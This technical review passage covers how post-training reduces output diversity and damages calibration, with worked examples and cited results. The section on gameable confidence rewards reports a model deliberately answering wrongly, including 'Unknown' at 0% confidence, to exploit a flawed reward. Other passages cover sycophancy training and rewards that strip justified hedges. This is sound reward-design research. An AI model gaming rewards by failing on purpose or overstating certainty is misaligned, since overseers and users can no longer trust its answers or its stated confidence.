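Each outcome's push is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. In the earlier lookup table, the two right answers had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so the average reward is 0.8 and both answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer gains probability faster, which increases its push. Random sampling can also give the rarer answer an early lead, and the same feedback then favours it. This would explain the runs that settled on 2.

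Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation supports this only while some outcomes earn less reward than others. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. The drift toward collapse also slows as wrong answers disappear, so both right answers in the lookup table were still common at 99% accuracy.

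Their own experiment shows a much more complete collapse. An agent moved across a grid to either of two end points with identical rewards. It could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. Early in GRPO training it found both, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, despite a bonus for unpredictable choices. Language has a similar imbalance, since some ideas can be phrased in many more ways than others. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a separate forum post, argues along the same lines and proposes an update rule under which a given reward supplies only a finite amount of reinforcement.

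### Where variety falls during post-training

Much of the early evidence came from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). In summarization, PPO reduced the variety of outputs within and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. But the same study found no meaningful difference in instruction following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out.

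Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the losses more precisely. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. It comes in three lines:

- Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then DPO and RLVR.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT model and went through the same three kinds of training, with SFT data from a broader range of sources.
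- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and story writing. They removed any visible reasoning and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
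|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came from imitation, before training used any reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow style of two teachers. The Instruct line recovered some diversity during SFT, then lost much of it again during DPO. The design can't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also went through a second round of SFT, but the results do show that no single algorithm accounts for every collapse.

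*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions, the answers after DPO all had the same meaning. The results for Olmo's Think line differ, perhaps because of how varied the SFT data was. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

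Olmo Think's stories became more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied, so a count of distinct words would have missed the collapse. On a story-writing test, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which was not rewarded for creative writing, kept almost all of the base model's variety in fiction, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

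### Wrong answers, good answers and too much variety

Some of this lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, using only correct responses to exclude any drop caused by removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 83% of the drop remained. Between 57% and 64% remained for mathematics, 38% for the short programming tasks in MBPP, and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test.

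This helps reconcile the evidence of collapse with *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which, in Karouzos and colleagues' summary, found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. If a base model writes only one usable story in 16 attempts, variety among the other 15 doesn't help the user. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, with an effective number of 1.7 different solutions. Think and Instruct converged to between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. That is a modest narrowing per correct answer, and the tuned models give far more correct answers.

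Even so, similar answers make repeated sampling less useful. A common technique, voting, is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on them. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

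Judging whether a model has collapsed also requires knowing how much variety it should have. Skobelev and colleagues divide the collision probability of a model's answers by that of people's answers to the same prompt, and call the ratio R. An R of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. To account for responses that are similar but not identical, they replace exact matches with a similarity score.

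The tests covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large public surveys, three of the four had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were more repetitive than those of human respondents. On programming problems, which compared the structure of the models' solutions with that of human solutions, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. An R below 1 means the model's programs were more varied than people's.

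Fine-tuning on human answers moved R toward 1, whether it started above or below. Skobelev and colleagues explain why this should happen by showing that the two collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A KL of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. The bound also implies that SFT has no built-in tendency to collapse, provided that its examples come from the population the model should resemble, but Olmo's came from two teachers, a much narrower source.

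### Coverage after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts, and researchers have since disputed whether RLVR reduces solution coverage. To see how a base model can overtake its trained version, suppose the base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, while the trained model solves eight of them on 95% of its attempts and never solves the other two. The trained model's pass@1 is 76%, against 10% for the base model, but by k = 16 the base model leads by 81% to 80%.

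The Olmo results include a crossing of this kind between two fully trained models. On HumanEval, Think had the higher pass@1 (87.7% versus 81.2%), but Instruct had the higher pass@16 (98.2% versus 95.7%). Karouzos and colleagues also cite Dang and colleagues, who found that SFT on reasoning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@k, so SFT, like reinforcement learning, can trade coverage for reliability.

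The objective alone cannot explain a fall in pass@k on the training problems. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimum multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, it can't exceed exp(1/β), so the multiplier is at least 1. No correct answer becomes less likely, so pass@k can't fall for any k. A decline must therefore come from imperfect optimization or from the way training on some problems affects others through shared parameters. For instance, a network that learns to use one method on easy problems may stop using the rarer method that a hard problem needs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links the decline to overtraining.

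RLVR can also extend coverage, as it did when Prakash and Buvanesh's small model learned to find paths it had never sampled. The gains in *Don't Peek at the Answer* are weaker evidence, since a model that fails a problem eight times might still solve it with more attempts.

Pass@k is also hard to interpret when k is large. If a problem has ten possible final answers, guessing at random gives a pass@64 of 99.9%. A base model that overtakes a trained one at k = 64 may be able to solve the problems in more ways, or its guesses may only be more varied. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would help distinguish these cases. On GSM8K, all the Olmo models reached between 94% and 97% at k = 16, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference in coverage.

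### Default views and the ability to change them

On questions of value, a narrow default might be acceptable if the model could still take another view on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether it can. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, but DPO only to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only to Llama-3.1.

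Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, the models lost steerability, the ability to answer from the other side when told to. They lost more steerability with weaker KL penalties, under both DPO and RLHF.

Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models were refusing to follow the instruction or could no longer tell which option matched it. When steering failed, the models usually couldn't identify the matching option either. A little training on identification questions alone restored much of the steerability and left their default behavior mostly unchanged, so much of the ability was hidden and not lost. Steerability lasted longer when the models wrote freely instead of choosing an option, and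 some could still argue for a view whose option they no longer chose, but steerability in free writing also declined with further training.

The experiment trains a model toward one side of a single issue, whereas commercial training mixes many objectives. It therefore shows what one-sided data can do, but not how steerable current assistants are.

### What prompting and temperature can restore

A different prompt can restore a good deal of variety. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several responses in one reply, each with its probability, such as "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". They tested it at each training stage of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, by asking for continuations of poems. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling,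 the score stayed near 30% throughout. After DPO, it was 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt.

Asking for a list may account for part of the gain, because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4.

| Task | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
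|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced almost all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement came from asking for probabilities. The basic form of the method somewhat lowered writing quality, more so in smaller models.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They tried one intervention, suppressing the Think models' reasoning. Diversity did not recover, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on several tasks. That experiment rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but another prompt might still help.

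Prompting is less successful when a user needs independent random choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models which could describe an even distribution gave the same option in more than 94% of separate calls. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* addresses this by telling the model to write a random string first and derive its choice from it, which brings some reasoning models close to true random sampling. It may not help with open questions. In one comparison, 100 replies to "Name a shade of blue" contained 18 different shades with an ordinary prompt and 16 with a random string.

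Raising the temperature is the more familiar remedy, but it does little against an extreme preference. The sampler divides each possible token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports gaps of more than 14 between the scores of options that should have been equally likely. At T = 1, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. At T = 2 the odds are still about 1,100 to one, and bringing them down to two to one would take a temperature of about 20, at which the rest of the text would be gibberish.

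The formula for typicality bias shows what even an ideal temperature would cost. If one could apply the temperature to whole responses and set it to γ, the result would be

π*(y)^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r_true(y)/(α + β) )

The reference model's variety returns in full, but the reward for quality has only as much influence as it would under a penalty of α + β. In the example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, undoing the sharpening therefore weakens that influence as much as a penalty six times as strong would. Real samplers work one token at a time, so they don't produce exactly this result.

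### Training for variety

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL is an obvious thing to try, since forward KL punishes a model heavily for abandoning anything the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this case:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two answers that start at 50/50, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.02, the result is 91/9 instead of 99.3/0.7. That is a milder concentration, but still a strong one. If the rewards are equal, the starting ratio stays the same, exactly as with reverse KL. As GX-Chen and colleagues stress on their project page, the usual intuition that forward KL covers every good answer does not carry over to its use as a penalty.

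Their own remedy, called MARA, changes the reward. Among responses that score above a threshold, it picks the one most likely under the reference model, z, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

The bonus is just large enough to make all the good responses equally likely at the optimum. With it, the model learned in many runs of the task with 1 and 2 to produce both numbers about equally often. The table shows the results of a harder test, which trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. RLOO is a method similar to GRPO. The second reward model was not used in training.

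| Method | Reward in training | Second reward model | Distance between meanings | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA lowered reward only slightly and produced more kinds of answer, although with standard errors of about 0.25, only the forward KL version's gain is clear. It did not restore the distance in meaning between answers, possibly because making all good strings equally likely does not make all good ideas equally likely.

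Sinha and colleagues correct the update instead. Their method divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, so a correct answer that appears once in 16 samples receives a larger reward than one that appears ten times. They tested it on problems with a known, finite set of valid answers and measured what percentage of that set each trained model produced.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logic programs |
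|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| With rewards divided by frequency | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large, but the method requires a way to determine when two responses count as the same outcome. Essays almost never repeat word for word, so their raw frequencies would be of little use. Small groups are also a problem. With only four samples per group, the score on causal graphs was 17.6, barely above ordinary GRPO.

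Rewarding diversity in open-ended writing requires a measure of how different two responses are, and rewarding difference alone can encourage nonsense. To prevent this, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a diversity score by a quality score, so a response has to do well on both. DivPO, a variant of DPO, instead prefers unusual responses among those that pass a quality threshold.

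*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that gives the model a numbered role in its instructions, such as "You are role 3". During training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each response that passes a quality threshold earns a reward for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. Even with this threshold, the reward penalizes excessive length, switching languages and leaking the role label, because these are easy ways to make a response look different.

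Trained this way, Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 replies, compared with 18 before. On the paper's set of open-ended tasks, MoDA's average embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points over the starting model, with visible reasoning switched off in both, so there was no sign that capability fell on average. The threshold is fairly permissive. It equals the lowest score among five responses from the starting model, plus a fraction of the difference between the highest score and the mean. With a minimum of 2, a mean of 4, a maximum of 6 and a fraction of one half, the threshold is 3, so a response that scores below the model's average can still earn the diversity reward. The variety also comes from using several roles. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives its standard answer, which is an advantage for factual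 questions but leaves the default as narrow as standard training made it.

For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues maximize reward while holding the mix of views, as measured by another language model, close to a target the developer chooses. In theory, this constraint changes only the share of each view, not the best distribution of responses within it. In their experiments, reward rose on one cultural dimension while the mix of views on another moved closer to its target. The method doesn't determine what the target should be, and a 50/50 split would suit some disagreements much better than others.

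## Changes in calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers can break this match, because the favoured answer becomes more probable whether or not it is right. Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

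### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five of its answers, four of which are right, and 60% to the other five, two of which are right.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

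ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = [4(0.9 − 1)² + 1(0.9 − 0)² + 2(0.6 − 1)² + 3(0.6 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

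The table shows what happens if the model gives the same ten answers with different confidence.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score gets worse in that case and is best when the confidence in each group equals the accuracy. ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

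### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in three ways, and training can change one without changing the others.

- Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or to the options in a multiple-choice question.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "I am 80% sure" or "it might be".
- Agreement among samples is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning.

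Chatbot users normally see only the confidence a model states in its answers. Raters see it too, so preference data can influence it directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how often people relied on answers worded with different degrees of certainty, and how a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the same kinds of wording.

| Wording | How often people relied on it | Reward |
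|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 10% | −1.86 |

Under the formula used to fit reward models, a 5.9-point gap between the plain and hedged wordings implies a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain one. A language model trained against these scores would learn to drop its hedges, including the justified ones. Sampling at the maximum temperature, which flattens token probabilities, did not stop the models from favoring emphatic over hedged wording. Fixing token probabilities can therefore leave stated confidence unchanged.

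### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so the reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the guess earns 0.3 on average whether the model says it is 30% or 99% sure.

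Rewarding correct answers pushes token probabilities toward certainty. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. A calibrated model that samples its answers gives A a probability of 0.7 and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always answering A would make it right 70% of the time, so training raises A's probability toward 1, although A is right no more often than before. A KL penalty with weight β limits this shift but doesn't eliminate it. The average rewards of the two answers differ by 0.4, so at the optimum the odds of A are exp(0.4/β) times their original value. With β = 0.1, A's probability rises from 70% to 99.2%, and even with β = 1 it reaches 78%.

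A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring confidence under which a model does best, on average, by reporting its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward, due to Damani and colleagues (2025), that subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness. With a stated confidence of c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

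p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c²

which is largest at c = p, where it equals p². For the 30% guess, the choices now look like this.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier score subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, "99% sure" | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Guess, "30% sure" | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "I don't know", 0% sure | 0 | 0 |

Guessing is still the best choice, but only if the model states its uncertainty. A developer who wants the model to decline instead can use a scoring rule that Tan and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence below which the model should decline. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for declining.

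### Calibration after RLHF and DPO

Pretraining has no such bias toward certainty. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which is also a proper scoring rule. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the model's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

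*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, suggested that this kind of damage is largely superficial. A model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and 90% to 71%. The paper warns that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature can't correct. One such distortion is losing the ability to separate right from wrong answers, which AUROC measures. With two options, rescaling lowers every confidence but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

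A single temperature may also suit some words or subjects better than others, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small added component that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier calibration methods and preserved the gains from RLHF.

DPO has a similar effect on agreement among samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version trained further with SFT and one trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO the worst calibrated of the methods it compared. This fits the DPO loss, which doesn't tie the probability of either answer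 to how often such answers are right.

### Calibration after training with verifiable rewards

The evidence on how RLVR affects calibration is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on mathematics problems to train the version of Qwen3-8B that answers without visible reasoning. Because higher accuracy can lower ECE even if confidence stays too high, they also report a positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

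| Measure | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues' main evidence of harm is the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. In the text, they attribute these figures to AIME24, a set of competition problems, but their results table lists them as averages over the five tests. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505, while ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370.

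PCE leaves out some of the terms that make up ECE, so by the paper's definitions it can't be larger than ECE. Yet after GRPO, PCE averages 0.362 and ECE averages 0.248. The two must have been calculated differently, so it is safest to compare PCE values only with each other. AUROC is a more consistent sign of harm, since it fell for both kinds of confidence. After GRPO, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

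Even that result did not carry over to programming. On three coding tests, GRPO made the model's confidence more informative, raising its AUROC in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. But PCE also rose on all three, so by that measure the model became more overconfident.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, offer an explanation for the loss of ranking in mathematics. They compare the average log probability per token of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Let t be the right answer's value minus the wrong one's, so the model ranks the pair correctly when t is positive. They show that, apart from details such as clipping, GRPO's update raises the average of t, but this average can rise without more pairs being ranked correctly. For example, three pairs with t equal to 5, 5 and −1 have an average of 3, and three pairs with t equal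 to 1 have an average of 1. GRPO's objective is higher for the first set, even though it has one wrong ranking and the second has none.

The proof shows that GRPO may fail to improve the ranking, not that it must make it worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking gets worse because training overfits easy examples and makes both right and wrong answers more probable. They describe the model as becoming more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, but the averages they report do not show this. After GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 54% of pairs on AIME 2025, slightly better than chance.

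In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. Agreement earned 1 point and contradiction lost 1, with up to half a point more for confident language. Despite the paper's title, calibration changed little. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect. Rescaling the option probabilities with a fitted matrix lowered ECE to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original one, so this test shows no lasting damage.

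### Rewards that can be gamed through confidence

Adding a badly designed calibration term to the reward can give a model more reward for answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. For example, if the Brier score is the only penalty, a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, loses 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing.

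Tan and colleagues give three conditions a reward must meet to rule this out. Here f(c) is the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one.

- Higher confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones.
- Stating the true chance of being right must give the highest average reward.
- That highest average must increase with the chance of being right, so that a better answer always pays.

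They prove that a smooth reward meets a slightly weaker version of these conditions, in which the reward may also stay level, exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues' reward passes, since both ratios equal −2 and both rewards start at 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score breaks the last requirement, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. An honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever the model is less than 50% likely to be right. On the 30% guess, honesty earns −0.12 and a deliberate error earns 0.

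The researchers tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. In HotpotQA-Modified, the model answers from supplied documents after the researchers have randomly removed two of them. The "hybrid" reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Meets the conditions | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
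|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Weakly | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | No | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | Yes | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Hybrid | Yes | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model gave up mainly on the harder HotpotQA questions, as the theory predicts, because it was likely to get those wrong. Late in training with rewards of this kind, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But a reward that can be gamed does not always lead to gaming. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the same reward did almost no harm, with accuracy on hard problems at 31.9%, compared with 32.3% under a reward for correctness alone.

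Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee good results. The hybrid reward meets them, but it lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems by 20 points. The conditions describe what an ideal learner would do, and a real training run can fall short of that.

### What calibration costs in accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration during training. If a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to have higher confidence, an update that favours right answers also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. Their proof holds the model's accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration error. But the same update also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict is less certain than the proof suggests.

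Their remedy, DCPO, trains correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward updates only the score tokens. The table compares DCPO with GRPO and with RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, with results again averaged over the five mathematics tests.

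| Method | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | Stated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is 4 points less accurate than GRPO, but only about 1 point less accurate when the GRPO model also has to state its confidence. The gap was much larger on AIME24, where accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO.

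DCPO's results are good, but Tan and colleagues point out that its calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were only whether the answer was right, a model with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating 0%. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by basing the target partly on the share of sampled answers to the same question that were right. When they used that share alone, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209, presumably because the target no longer distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

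Wang and colleagues' method, CAPO, uses token probabilities rather than stated confidence. It replaces the average of t with a logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, the loss averages 0.44 for the three pairs at 5, 5 and −1 and 0.31 for the three pairs at 1, so the set with no wrong rankings now has the lower loss. The largest updates come from right answers with low probability and wrong answers with high probability. To avoid learning from lucky guesses and near misses, CAPO skips right answers to which the reference model gives very low probability and wrong ones to which it gives very high probability. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% after GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. CAPO trains only the order of the scores, so developers still can't read them as probabilities of being right.

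In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model without adding a calibration term. The model predicts whether each of its attempts will succeed, and training gives more weight to attempts whose outcome contradicts the prediction. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that failed ended at 34.2% with ordinary training and at between 20.9% and 24.9% with the extra weight, with no loss of average accuracy. Two comparisons weaken the case for the method. Ordinary training had already brought the rate down from 75.3%, and giving extra weight to every failed attempt, whatever the prediction, lowered it to 25.0%. On tool use, weighting attempts at random did about as well as two of the three settings they tried.

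### Repairs after training, and protections nobody has isolated

Further SFT can restore calibration after reinforcement learning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks with SFT, GRPO or DPO. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice tasks. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. SFT on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, but SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. With better calibration, a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence was low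 gained 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy on a trivia test with 58% of the lookups.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to adjust that of a post-trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO, this lowered ECE on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. The two models need not be related, since using Gemma-3-12B lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

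None of these experiments directly tests whether keeping the trained model close to a well-calibrated starting model protects calibration, because none compares the same training with and without a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues set the penalty to zero throughout. Sahoo used a coefficient of 0.1 in every GRPO run, so the lack of a clear effect in those runs could be due to the penalty, the model's resistance or the short training. The example with answers A and B suggests that a penalty would reduce overconfidence but would have to be very strong to prevent it.

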